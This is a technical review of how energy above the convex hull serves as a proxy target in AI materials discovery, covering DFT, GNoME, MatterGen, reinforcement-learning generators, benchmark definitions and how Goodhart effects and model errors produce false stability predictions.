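# Computed stability as the target in AI materials discovery, and where it parts from scientific value

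## What the energy above the hull measures and what it stands in for

Computational materials discovery is the search for new crystalline compounds by calculation, before anyone tries to make them. Batteries, solar cells and transistors depend on such compounds. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Matbench Discovery* that experiments have covered about 100,000 combinations of elements and simulations about ten million, while simple rules about charge and electronegativity would permit more than ten billion four-element compounds. AI systems such as Google DeepMind's GNoME now propose candidates far faster than laboratories could test them.

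Researchers usually rank the candidates by one computed number, the energy above the convex hull. This is roughly the energy per atom that a crystal would release by decomposing into the most stable mixture of other known substances. A crystal that would release nothing counts as stable. The calculation takes much less work than an experiment, and it works the same way for oxides and alloys. But researchers want compounds that a laboratory can make and that are worth making, and a low energy above the hull doesn't guarantee either.

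### From a crystal to an energy

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern. The smallest repeating block is the unit cell. The cell's side lengths and angles, plus the position of each atom inside it, fully describe the crystal. Chemists call crystals polymorphs if they have the same composition (the same elements in the same proportions) but different structures. Diamond and graphite, for example, are polymorphs of carbon.

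Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical approximation for computing a crystal's energy from the element and position of every atom in its repeating cell. The program calculates how the electrons are distributed around the atoms, then uses that distribution to compute the total energy. It then adjusts the atoms' positions and the cell's shape to lower the energy until it stops decreasing, a step called relaxation. One ingredient of the theory, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact formula, so every DFT result depends on an approximation to it. The standard calculation describes a perfect, endlessly repeating crystal at absolute zero.

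DFT takes fewer resources than laboratory synthesis, but it still uses a lot of computing time. According to Riebesell and colleagues, it takes up to 45% of the core hours on the British supercomputer Archer2 and over 70% of the materials-science allocation at NERSC, an American computing centre. Researchers therefore want machine-learned potentials, which are neural networks trained on DFT results that estimate energies orders of magnitude faster, with some loss of accuracy.

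### Building the hull

A DFT total energy means nothing by itself, because only differences between energies have physical content. The usual first step is to subtract the energy of the same atoms in their pure elements, which gives the formation energy. The example in the Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, a methods page from a large open database of DFT results, is barium titanate, BaTiO₃:

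E_f(BaTiO₃) = E(BaTiO₃) − E(Ba) − E(Ti) − 3 E(O)

Dividing by the five atoms in the formula gives a value per atom, so compounds with long and short formulas can be compared. A negative value means the elements release energy when they combine.

For two elements, A and B, formation energy per atom can be plotted against the fraction of B, with the pure elements at 0 by definition. The convex hull is the lower boundary of the plotted points, the shape a string would take if pulled tight beneath them. If the only known compound is AB, at −0.50 eV/atom, the hull runs straight from A down to AB, then straight up to B. The known or computed crystals used to construct the hull are its reference phases.

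Each point on a straight segment of the hull is the energy of a mixture of the two phases at the segment's ends. For example, four atoms with the composition A₃B can always separate into two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB. The A atoms contribute 0 and the AB unit contributes −1.00 eV, so the mixture averages −0.25 eV/atom, which is the height of the hull at that composition.

A candidate crystal of composition A₃B with a formation energy of −0.22 eV/atom therefore lies 0.03 eV, or 30 meV, per atom above the hull. It should decompose into A and AB if its atoms can rearrange. A candidate at −0.28 eV/atom lies 30 meV/atom below the existing hull. No mixture of known phases has an energy that low, so the candidate becomes a new corner, and the hull now runs from A through A₃B and AB to B.

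Redrawing the hull changes the standing of other compounds. Imagine a crystal A₂B at −0.34 eV/atom. Before the discovery of A₃B, the hull at one third B stood at about −0.333, and A₂B would have counted as stable by 7 meV/atom. Afterwards the hull there drops to about −0.353, and the same crystal sits 13 meV/atom above it. Nothing about A₂B has changed. The energy above the hull belongs to a crystal and its reference phases jointly, and Bartel, in *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, points out that a value predicted in 2021 may differ by 2031 simply because chemists have found new competitors. This is likelier for compounds of many elements, whose neighbourhoods chemists have explored less. (The geometry carries over to any number of elements. With three, the hull is a surface over a triangle of compositions.)

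A related quantity, the decomposition energy, can also be negative. For a crystal above the hull, it equals the energy above the hull, so the A₃B candidate at −0.22 scores +30 meV/atom on both. For a stable crystal, the energy above the hull is 0, but the decomposition energy is the crystal's distance below a hull drawn without it, so the candidate at −0.28 scores −30 meV/atom. The negative value is useful because it shows how large an error in the calculation would change the crystal's classification from stable to unstable.

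Papers are not consistent about whether the hull includes the material being tested. Strictly, it does, so nothing can lie below it. But many benchmarks hold the hull fixed and compare new materials against it. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* describes a leaderboard that tests every model against the same hull of DFT energies from a 2022 release of the Materials Project. A "discovery" there is a crystal that the model correctly places below all the known competitors. Its "energy above the hull" can be negative, which means that it lies below the old hull.

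### Why formation energy does not settle the matter

A negative formation energy shows only that a compound is stable against decomposing into pure elements, which is seldom the reaction that determines its stability. In *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability*, Bartel, Weimer and colleagues (2018) identified the relevant decomposition reaction for 56,791 compounds in the Materials Project. The products were only other compounds in 63% of cases and a mixture of compounds and elements in 34%. Only 3% of the compounds competed solely with elements, as AB did in the example before A₃B was found. Among compounds of three or more elements, the share was below 1%.

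In a later and larger set of 85,014 lowest-energy structures from the same database, Bartel counts 46,582 (about 55%) that have a negative formation energy, and so would pass a search based on formation energy alone, but are unstable against decomposition.

The hull comparison also reduces the effect of DFT's errors when both sides of a reaction are solid compounds, because the errors are similar for similar substances and much of the error cancels. For such reactions, Bartel and colleagues found an average disagreement with experiment of about 35 meV/atom, far smaller than the errors in formation energies and close to the uncertainty of the measurements. That is still slightly larger than the 30 meV/atom margins in the A–B example.

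### How far above the hull is too far

Most searches set the cutoff above zero to include metastable candidates, which lie above the hull but close enough that someone might still make them. They do this because calculations are inexact and some compounds exist without being stable. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure but persists because its carbon atoms would have to cross a large energy barrier to rearrange. Chemists have made many thousands of compounds that DFT places above the hull.

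Researchers have not agreed on how close to the hull is close enough. Bartel and colleagues report screening cutoffs from about 20 to about 200 meV/atom. Benchmarks for AI generators often use 100 meV/atom, which *GEM-x* (2026), a paper on one such generator, describes as a screening heuristic, not a definitive measure of whether a crystal can be made. The tolerable energy above the hull varies with chemistry and can be higher for nitrides than for oxides. For polymorphs, one proposed upper limit with a physical basis is the energy of the glassy, disordered form of the same composition, above which a crystal should be impossible to make.

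The main empirical support for the 100 meV figure is that nearly all observed inorganic solids lie on the hull or within roughly 100 meV/atom of it, as Metni, Ruple and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Generative models for crystalline materials*. This is good evidence for rejecting candidates far above that line, but much weaker evidence that the remaining ones can be made. It concerns the share of made compounds that lie near the hull, whereas someone screening candidates needs to know the share of near-hull candidates that could be made. These shares can differ enormously when a machine can propose millions of crystals that no chemist ever considered. Metni and colleagues rightly say that a low energy above the hull is necessary but not sufficient for synthesis, though even "necessary" has to be read loosely because the threshold varies so much from one chemistry to another.

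### What the calculation leaves out

Temperature is the most obvious omission. At room temperature it matters little; across 647 structures, Bartel and colleagues found that vibrations and heat capacity shifted formation energies by about 7 meV/atom on average. But chemists usually make inorganic solids in hot furnaces, because atoms in a solid hardly move otherwise. There the quantity that decides stability is the Gibbs energy,

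G = H − TS

where H is the enthalpy, T the temperature and S the entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements the atoms can adopt. The entropy term grows with temperature. For aluminium oxide, Bartel gives a formation energy of about −3.4 eV/atom at absolute zero and a Gibbs formation energy of about −2.8 at 1000 K.

When every substance in a reaction is a solid, a shift of 0.6 eV usually matters little, even though the method works in tens of meV, because the energies tend to shift together and the difference between them stays about the same. The shift matters more when a reaction involves a gas. Some metal oxides that are stable when cold, for example, give off oxygen when hot and turn into a different oxide. Entropy also favours site disorder, in which two or more elements share one kind of position in the crystal at random, whereas the standard calculation gives each atom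 its own position.

A material's stability also depends on its surroundings. The ordinary hull describes a closed system, but working devices are rarely closed, and a single energy at a fixed composition can't show how stability changes as a material gains or loses atoms. Lithium thiophosphate, Li₃PS₄, is a candidate solid electrolyte for batteries. In calculations that let lithium flow in and out, it is stable at 2.1 volts, but at 0 volts it takes up lithium and breaks down, and at 3 volts it loses lithium and breaks down into different products.

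A thermodynamically stable crystal may still have no practical synthesis route. For a solid to form, its atoms must diffuse and a first seed of the new crystal must appear before competing compounds do. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026), a paper on chemical bonding in materials informatics, lists these processes among the reasons synthesis is especially hard to predict for solids, and describes the energy above the hull as purely thermodynamic.

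*Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) examines 1,057 crystals from a generator called Chemeleon, all within 100 meV/atom of the hull, and scores each on a second thermodynamic measure based on the reactions that could produce it. The two scores correlated only weakly within this group, and just 40% of the crystals also scored under 100 meV/atom on the reaction measure. Crystals with similar hull distances can therefore score quite differently once reactions are considered. The 40% is not an estimate of how many crystals could be made, because the reaction measure is itself a computed heuristic and the energies came from a machine-learned potential.

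Finally, the energy above the hull indicates almost nothing about whether a crystal is new or useful. A generator that produced only table salt, which is stable, would have a perfect stability record. A crystal strictly below the existing hull is new in the limited sense that it can't be one of the hull's reference phases, but a trivial variation on a known compound can meet that condition too. Determining whether the crystal conducts ions, emits light or holds a magnetic field takes a separate calculation or experiment.

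### The goal behind the number

The most useful description of the goal comes from *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), a critical assessment of GNoME's predictions by the experimental chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri. They ask that a predicted material be credible, novel and useful. It is credible if an experimenter could make it with the proposed composition and structure, novel if it is more than a trivial extension of known compounds, and useful if there is at least some evidence of a function.

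They add to the last demand that people in their field call a compound a material only when it shows some functionality. A list of predicted crystals, however stable, is therefore a list of proposed compounds. The distinction marks a real gap between the calculation and the claims people make for it.

One objection to the demand for usefulness is that it asks too much too early. Nobody knows at the time of discovery what most compounds are good for, and Cheetham and Seshadri themselves observe that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds already known. On this view, adding to the stock of known compounds is valuable even before anyone has found a use for the additions. The argument is sound, provided that someone can actually make the new compounds and that they differ from the existing ones. It therefore relaxes the demand for usefulness but relies more on the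 other two demands.

The energy above the hull bears mainly on one of the three, credibility, and only on part of it. Researchers use it anyway because temperature effects and the various entropies take too much computation to calculate for large numbers of candidates. Riebesell and colleagues chose the hull distance for their benchmark as the best compromise between signal and available data. That seems right for a first filter, which only discards candidates, but the situation changes when a system searches for the candidates that score best.

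### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of their actual goal, usually because the goal is too slow or expensive to measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an example from language models. Checking whether an answer is helpful takes careful human work, so OpenAI trains a second model to predict human preferences and optimizes the language model against those predictions, taking care not to optimize too much.

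This care is needed because of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart first proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, as a remark about statistical regularities that collapse when used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a tighter definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

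- In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scores on an imperfect proxy also chooses the cases where the error happened to be favourable.
- In the *extremal* variant, optimization pushes into unusual territory where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In the *causal* variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not carry through to the goal, like a teacher who raises marks by altering them.
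- In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different aims exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is M = G + noise, where G is the goal. If G and the noise both follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, a candidate with a proxy score of 100 has an expected goal value of only 50, because on average half of its score is noise. The top scorer is still the best choice available, but its expected goal value is lower than its score. This happens with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of optimizing agents, treats this variant as the easiest to correct for, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score.

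Extremal failures are worse, and the same essay compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Inside the familiar range the errors are noise, but outside it the rule itself may be wrong, with little warning. The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether further optimization is merely useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form) depends on the shape of the errors' tail. Long tails, meaning errors that are occasionally huge, favour the harmful outcome. In a search through millions of crystals, the average error of an energy calculation may therefore matter less than the rare gross errors, because a search for the lowest energies will tend to find them.

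By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, though, a proxy's shortcoming is a Goodhart effect only if optimization destroys a relationship between the proxy and the goal. The energy above the hull never carried much information about conductivity or magnetism, so a generator that minimizes it and produces useless crystals has not broken a correlation, because the target was incomplete from the start. The energy above the hull is more closely related to whether a crystal can be made, since nearly every compound that chemists have made lies near the hull. It is an open empirical question how much of that relationship survives among crystals that a machine selected for being near the hull.

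## How GNoME and later generators are steered by stability

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) filters a very large number of candidates by their energy above the hull. Most later generators are trained to produce crystals similar to those already near the hull, and some are rewarded directly for low energy above the hull.

### GNoME's search loop

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, began with 2021 snapshots of the Materials Project and a similar collection, the Open Quantum Materials Database. They produced more than a billion candidates by element substitution, which keeps a known crystal's arrangement of atoms but swaps one element for another. To estimate which swaps were plausible, they used an existing statistical model based on known compounds. They removed the model's penalty for rare swaps, to move the search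 further from familiar chemistry, and excluded swaps that gave a composition already in the databases.

Ordinary substitution replaces every atom of an element, so it can't turn a perovskite (a common structure among oxides) into a double perovskite, in which two metals each take half of the positions that one metal held. GNoME therefore also makes symmetry-aware partial substitutions, which replace only some of the atoms. To limit the number of combinations, it tries only the replacements that the crystal's symmetry makes distinct. About 61% of GNoME's final stable crystals trace back to a partial substitution.

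A graph neural network then estimates each candidate's energy. It represents atoms as nodes and links those less than 4 Å apart. Over several steps it updates each atom's description using those of its neighbours, then converts the result into a total energy. A substituted crystal usually starts at the wrong size because the new atoms are larger or smaller than the old ones, so the program tries 20 volumes and keeps the lowest predicted energy. The program uses the median prediction of ten separately trained networks.

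The program compares each candidate's predicted energy with those of the known competing phases. Candidates with a predicted decomposition energy below 50 meV/atom pass, and for each composition only the candidate with the lowest predicted energy goes on to a DFT calculation. The threshold is generous to allow for errors in the energies predicted for unrelaxed structures.

A second route starts from a chemical formula alone. If a network predicts that the formula is within 50 meV/atom of stability, the program generates 100 random arrangements of its atoms and relaxes them with DFT. This method, called random structure searching, can find arrangements that no known crystal has, but for some formulas only a few of the 100 calculations finish successfully.

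The DFT results from both routes become training data for the next round, and the stable crystals become starting points for further substitutions. Over six rounds the network's average error fell from 21 to 11 meV/atom. The search found 2.2 million structures below the earlier hull, but only 381,000 of them lie on the updated hull. Other new crystals displaced the remaining five in six, as A₃B displaced A₂B in the earlier example. The new crystals also displaced at least 5,000 that the databases had listed as stable.

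### What the hit rates measure

GNoME's hit rate is the share of crystals predicted to be stable that DFT then confirms as stable relative to the Materials Project. It rose from below 6% to above 80% for candidates with a known structure, and from under 3% to 33% for candidates with only a formula, with 100 random structures tried per formula. Merchant and colleagues report a rate of about 1% for earlier work.

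These are large improvements in predicting DFT results. The hit rate doesn't measure agreement with experiment, because DFT is used both to produce the training data and to determine which predictions count as hits. A hit also may not be among the 381,000, because it is compared with the older Materials Project hull. As outside checks, Merchant and colleagues recomputed some of the crystals with a more accurate functional and found 736 matches with structures that experimenters had made independently. They list synthesizability among the open problems.

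The DFT step protects against the regressional Goodhart effect by catching candidates that scored well only because of the network's errors. But it doesn't catch DFT's own errors, which the network learns to reproduce when it retrains on the results.

### Imitating crystals near the hull

MatterGen, a generator from Microsoft, produces crystals without starting from a particular known one. It is a diffusion model, a type also common in image generation. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) explain in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* that training begins by damaging known crystals in small steps, which hide the atoms' identities, move the atoms towards random positions and distort the cell. A neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new crystal, the program starts from a random arrangement and applies the learned repairs until the structure is clean.

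This training objective does not include energy. Stability influences training through the choice of examples, 607,683 computed crystals on or near the hull. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CrystalREPA*, describe such generators as learning what stable crystals look like, with little information about what makes them stable. When they predicted formation energies from the generators' internal representations, the results were much worse than when they used representations from machine-learned potentials. They then trained generators to align their representations with those of the potentials. For a version of MatterGen trained on a smaller dataset, the share of metastable crystals rose from 57.4% to an average of 62.7%, while the share of novel crystals fell from 64.6% to 61.8%.

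Generators that imitate the databases also reproduce their biases. Metni and colleagues note that the databases overrepresent certain elements and structure types, partly because chemists have historically studied some more than others, although nobody has an unbiased collection to measure the effect against.

A user can also give MatterGen a target energy above the hull, after further training on labelled crystals. Zeni and colleagues set this target to zero when they searched particular combinations of elements. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes a search among oxides of hafnium and zirconium with a target of about 100 meV/atom. The ferroelectric phase of interest typically lies about 50 meV/atom above the most stable one, so targeting the lowest possible energy could have steered the search away from it.

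### How the S.U.N. check works

Researchers rank generators mainly by their S.U.N. rate, the share of generated crystals that are stable, unique and novel, or by the looser mSUN rate, which also counts metastable crystals. *LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard procedure that takes 2,500 crystals from each generator.

1. The program discards invalid structures, such as those with atoms less than 0.7 Å apart, an implausible density or electric charges that can't balance.
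2. A structure-matching tool compares the remaining crystals with one another and removes duplicates.
3. The same tool looks for each crystal in LeMat-Bulk, a reference set of about five million computed structures, and removes any that it finds.
4. Three machine-learned potentials estimate the energy above the hull, and the program averages their answers.

A surviving crystal whose energy is at or below the hull counts towards the S.U.N. rate. One that is above the hull by no more than 100 meV/atom counts towards the mSUN rate, which the benchmark reports separately.

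The uniqueness and novelty checks depend on how much two structures may differ and still count as the same. *Framework-Conditional Open Materials Generation* (2026), which follows this benchmark, sets the matching tool's tolerance for atomic positions to 0.1. With a looser tolerance, more crystals would count as duplicates or as already known.

In the stability check, each potential uses a hull built from its own energies, because its errors then partly cancel. Betala and colleagues tested this against DFT's classification of crystals within 10 meV/atom of the hull. For one potential, the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and missed crystals (1 is perfect), rose from 0.66 with a DFT hull to 0.81 with the potential's own hull.

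Betala and colleagues tested 12 generators, and none had a S.U.N. rate above 1%. MatterGen had the highest mSUN rate, 15.8%, but only two of its 2,500 crystals met the strict standard. Even in a sample of Materials Project entries marked as experimental, only 2.2% had an energy above the hull of zero or less. One reason for the low rates is that the benchmark scores structures as submitted, and atoms slightly out of place raise the energy. When the team relaxed the output of a generator called ADiT before scoring it, its stable share rose from 0.1% to 17.6%.

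They also tested a method with no generative model, which puts random elements into known prototypes and keeps the results that a machine-learned potential predicts to be metastable. Its mSUN rate was 14.1%, close to MatterGen's. The built-in stability filter gave this simpler method an advantage, but the result shows that a high mSUN rate doesn't require a model that has learned much about crystals.

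### Rewarding low hull energy

Reinforcement learning makes stability an explicit objective. The generator proposes crystals, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring proposals more likely. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (Cao and Wang, 2025) applies this method to CrystalFormer, which writes a crystal as a sequence of symbols. The reward is −E_hull, the negative of the energy above the hull. DFT would take too much computation for so many evaluations, so a machine-learned potential called Orb estimates the energies.

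Training maximizes the average value of

−E_hull(x) − τ ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the tuned generator produces crystal x, and p₀(x) is the probability before tuning. The second term penalizes departures from the original generator, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(−E_hull(x)/τ)

Cao and Wang set τ to 0.1. With energies in eV/atom, tuning would multiply the odds of generating a crystal on the hull, rather than one 100 meV/atom above it, by about 2.7. A smaller τ would strengthen the preference for crystals closer to the hull.

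The share of crystals within 100 meV/atom of the hull rose from 44.7% to 73.4%. The share that were also unique and novel rose less, from 15.3% to 21.6%, because the reward did not include novelty. Orb supplied both the reward and these final scores, so the gains may partly reflect its errors. A gentler method, which retrained the generator on its own stable output, raised the share of stable, unique and novel crystals to 18.3%.

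In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) added rewards for novelty and diversity, along with safeguards against exploits that had appeared in earlier versions. Their generator's mSUN rate on LeMat-GenBench rose from 13.4% to 45.5%.

*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes two systems, MatInvent and RLFEF, that reward low formation energy instead of closeness to the hull. A crystal can have a low formation energy and still lie far above the hull. In LeMat-GenBench, crystals from the generator Crystal-GFN had the lowest average formation energy of the 12 generators, −1.34 eV/atom, but they lay 2.05 eV/atom above the hull on average, and none came within 100 meV/atom of it. Betala and colleagues consider Crystal-GFN overoptimized for formation energy.

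### One name for several tests

Papers that report a S.U.N. rate often define it differently. Zeni and colleagues, who introduced the measure with MatterGen, count any crystal within 100 meV/atom of the hull as stable, as do Cao and Wang. Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, require a crystal to lie below the hull and contain at least two elements. They check novelty only against MP-20, a set of about 45,000 small-cell crystals from the Materials Project.

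| Source | Limit for "stable" | Source of energies | Hull | Novelty checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeni and colleagues | 100 meV/atom above hull | DFT | About 850,000 structures from three databases | The same structures plus about 118,000 disordered ones |
| Cao and Wang | 100 meV/atom above hull | Orb | Alexandria database | Training set drawn from Alexandria |
| Betala and colleagues | On or below hull | Average of three potentials | LeMat-Bulk, about 5 million structures | LeMat-Bulk |
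| Nazarov and colleagues | Below hull | CHGNet, another potential | Materials Project, 2023 | MP-20 |

The reference set matters most when the threshold is strict. Zeni and colleagues ran DFT on 1,024 MatterGen crystals and found 13% below the Materials Project hull, but only 3% below their larger combined hull. With a cutoff of 100 meV/atom, the figures were 78% and 75%. In LeMat-GenBench, replacing MP-20 with LeMat-Bulk as the reference set cut the share of PLaID++ structures counted as stable from 27.2% to 6.4%.

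A generator's rate also depends on how many crystals are drawn, because each new one has to differ from all the earlier ones. In tests by Nazarov and colleagues, a reinforced version of the generator Chemeleon2 led with 19.05% at 2,000 draws but fell to 7.70% at 100,000. Their best generator fell from 17.15% to 10.32% over the same range, which put it ahead. In *Generative AI for Crystal Structures*, De Breuck, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no agreed threshold or reference hull across the field and declined to rank the models they reviewed. That seems right for rates taken from separate papers, though a shared benchmark allows comparisons under its own rules.

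### Why researchers chose this target

Researchers would prefer to score synthesizability directly, but De Breuck and colleagues point out that nobody has the large-scale synthesis tests needed to standardize such a measure. They consider energy more robust in many cases. Machine-learned potentials can quickly estimate the energy of almost any proposed crystal without a chemist's involvement. Data on useful properties are much scarcer. MatterGen's developers had over 600,000 structures for basic training but only 5,000 labelled with bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression.

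Computed stability is also connected to what chemists have made. MatterGen, trained on crystals near the hull, reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally verified structures that were absent from its training data. This doesn't show what fraction of its new proposals can be made.

The calculation is also much easier to run than a laboratory test, so researchers can select from far more candidates. Fewer than one in 2,600 of the candidates GNoME screened are on its final list.

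## How energy errors and missing competitors produce false stability

A crystal can look stable when it isn't, either because its computed energy is too low or because the hull lacks a competitor that would displace it. A search that keeps one candidate in thousands for its low energy tends to collect these mistakes. They would matter little if researchers computed only a few compounds that they already had reason to believe in.

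### Why low energies attract errors

Suppose, for illustration, that the true hull distances of a pool of candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 meV/atom and a standard deviation of 50 meV/atom. About 2.3% of the candidates are then truly stable. Suppose the computed distances also contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 25 meV/atom, as often too high as too low.

Now take a candidate with a computed distance of exactly zero. It could be a crystal near the hull with a small error, or one well above the hull with a large favourable error. The pool contains many more crystals well above the hull, which shifts the odds towards the second explanation. Bayes' rule gives

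expected true distance = (σ²t + s²μ)/(σ² + s²) = (2500 × 0 + 625 × 100)/3125 = 20 meV/atom

where t is the computed distance, μ and σ are the pool's mean and standard deviation, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. The remaining uncertainty is about 22 meV/atom, which leaves about a 19% chance that the candidate is truly stable.

The errors average zero over the whole pool but not over the candidates that pass, which is the regressional Goodhart effect. The filter still helps a great deal, since about 45% of the candidates computed to be on or below the hull are truly stable, compared with 2.3% of the pool. A candidate needs a computed distance from the hull of −25 meV/atom for an even chance of being stable, and about −61 meV/atom for a 90% chance.

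Correlated errors reduce the effect, because the hull distance is the difference between the candidate's energy and that of a competing mixture. If each energy has an independent error of 25 meV/atom, the difference has an error of about 35 meV/atom. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for an oxide competing with similar oxides, the error in the difference falls to about 11 meV/atom. At that error, the borderline candidate's expected distance drops to about 5 meV/atom and its chance of being stable rises to about 33%. Smaller errors can't raise the chance above one half as long as more candidates lie just above the hull than just below it, but they do reduce the number of candidates whose stability is uncertain.

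DFT benefits from this cancellation more than machine-learning models do. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) point out in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* that models given only a chemical formula can predict formation energies usefully but do much worse on decomposition energies. They attribute the difference to the models' errors being random, whereas DFT's are systematic.

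### Accurate models and false positives

The Matbench Discovery benchmark gives each model the unrelaxed structures of 215,488 crystals from the WBM dataset, which Wang, Botti and Marques made by substituting elements in known compounds. In DFT calculations, about 15% of these crystals lie on or below the Materials Project hull.

A lower average error doesn't always mean fewer false positives. Riebesell and colleagues compared two versions of a network called CGCNN, one of which was also trained on slightly distorted structures. That version had a lower average error than the original, 113 meV/atom against 138. But only 39% of the crystals it predicted to be stable were stable, against 44% for the original. Its predictions clustered more tightly around the stability threshold of zero, where a small error can change the classification.

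All the models in the initial comparison also predicted too many stable crystals. They were more likely to misclassify a crystal 200 meV/atom above the hull as stable than one 200 meV/atom below it as unstable. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that the training data causes this bias. The Materials Project contains an unusually high share of stable crystals, so models trained on it may assign low energies even to poor arrangements of atoms.

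Newer models are far more accurate. The table shows selected entries, as of late November 2026, from the leaderboard that Riebesell and colleagues maintain.

| Model | Year added | Average error (meV/atom) | Share of "stable" predictions that DFT confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 2022 | 75 | 44% |
| CHGNet | 2023 | 63 | 51% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 2023 | 57 | 58% |
| NequIP-GNoME | 2024 | 35 | 84% |
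| ORB v3 | 2025 | 24 | 90% |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 2026 | 17 | 93% |

These figures imply about 24,000 false positives in the test set for CHGNet and about 2,300 for the 2026 model, which tops the leaderboard. But the 93% probably overstates that model's performance. In *CrystalJev*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 99.4% of the test crystals have a structural counterpart in the Alexandria database, which supplied training data for the newest models. The test pool also has an unusually high share of stable crystals. When Kang and colleagues made new candidates by substitution and ran DFT on a random sample, only 5.7% were stable. At the top model's error rates, about 82% of its "stable" predictions would be correct in a pool with that share of stable crystals.

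False positives are most common close to zero. Kang and colleagues looked at candidates that potentials trained on Materials Project data had placed within 5 meV/atom of the hull. Depending on the potential, only 19% to 46% were stable according to DFT. Part of the reason is that the candidates were unevenly spread: within 25 meV/atom of the hull, 1.6 times as many lay above it as below. Kang and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a candidate with predicted distance t is stable:

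P(stable | t) = Φ((b − κs² − t)/s)

Here b is the model's average error near the hull, s is the spread of its errors, κ measures how steeply the number of candidates rises with distance from the hull, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula uses only information from near the hull. Across the models, its values at the threshold correlated with the measured values at 0.96. In the illustrative case above, where κ is 0.04 per meV, it gives 16%, close to the exact 19%.

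Candidates predicted to lie far below the hull are usually more likely to be stable. EquiformerV2, a potential from 2024, was correct for about 77% of its "stable" predictions overall, but for about 97% of the 10,000 it ranked most stable. For the older models that predict an energy directly, without relaxing the structure, precision fell to 60% or less within the first 5,000 crystals, and for several of them it then recovered slightly further down the ranking. If the errors followed a bell curve, the top of the ranking should be its most reliable part. The dip suggests that these models occasionally make very large errors, which produce the long tails that El-Mhamdi and Hoang identify as the dangerous case.

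### Tests that search for failures

A benchmark can reveal only the errors that its fixed test cases expose. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to look for other errors. The agents propose a physical reason why a potential might fail, test it with simulations that need little compute and comparisons with other potentials, and pass the strongest case to a human expert.

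One run examined MACE-MPA-0, a potential whose "stable" predictions are correct about 85% of the time on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard. For atoms and molecules attached to metal surfaces, it gave some relaxed combinations a higher energy than their separated parts. This happened in 27 of 40 combinations of certain transition metals with adsorbates containing oxygen or fluorine, and in none of the 72 other combinations. The Materials Project applies an extra energy term, the Hubbard U correction, only to compounds of those metals with oxygen or fluorine. Mixing corrected and uncorrected energies in the training data likely caused the error. The run had rediscovered a problem that other researchers had already reported, so the human expert didn't order new DFT calculations.

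An earlier version of the system found a fault that Okuno and colleagues did check with DFT. For carbon monoxide on copper, MACE-MPA-0 matched the measured binding energy to within 0.04 eV, but it predicted an energy barrier of 0.208 eV as the molecule left the surface. DFT gave 0.022 eV along the same path. The benchmark contained only the bound position. Neither case measures how often a crystal falsely appears stable, but together they show that a potential can do well on a benchmark and still have a large error in one area of chemistry. A search for low energies will favour materials whose energies the potential underestimates.

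Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Materials*, searched for whole chemistries where potentials fail. They found that CHGNet, MACE and a third potential mostly failed on different compositions. A common measure of uncertainty, how much a prediction changes when the atoms move slightly, was almost unrelated to failure (a correlation of 0.04). This evidence is weak because the test structures had atoms in deliberately artificial positions. The paper's headline figure, that CHGNet misses 93% of stable crystals in a sample from WBM, is also hard to accept because Matbench Discovery reports that it misses 24%. Riebesell and colleagues give better evidence that models fail on different examples, since the potentials they compared were all wrong together on only 4% of them. But comparing potentials can't reveal an error in the DFT data they all learned from.

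### Rechecking GNoME with a better functional

GNoME's energies come from DFT with the PBE functional, which is fast enough for very large searches. To test whether the search had overfitted to PBE, Merchant and colleagues recomputed the energies of some of the crystals with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional that takes about five times as long. With r²SCAN, 84% of the two- and three-element crystals still had lower energies than their competitors, and 86.8% of the four-element crystals they tested remained stable.

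Some crystals would fail the recheck even without a selection effect, because the functionals also disagree about known compounds. Merchant and colleagues report a 90% pass rate for the Materials Project. GNoME's crystals did slightly worse, as expected for crystals selected for low PBE energies, but the difference is too small for most of the list to be an artefact of PBE. Still, if 13% to 16% of all 381,000 crystals failed the recheck, about 50,000 to 61,000 entries would be false.

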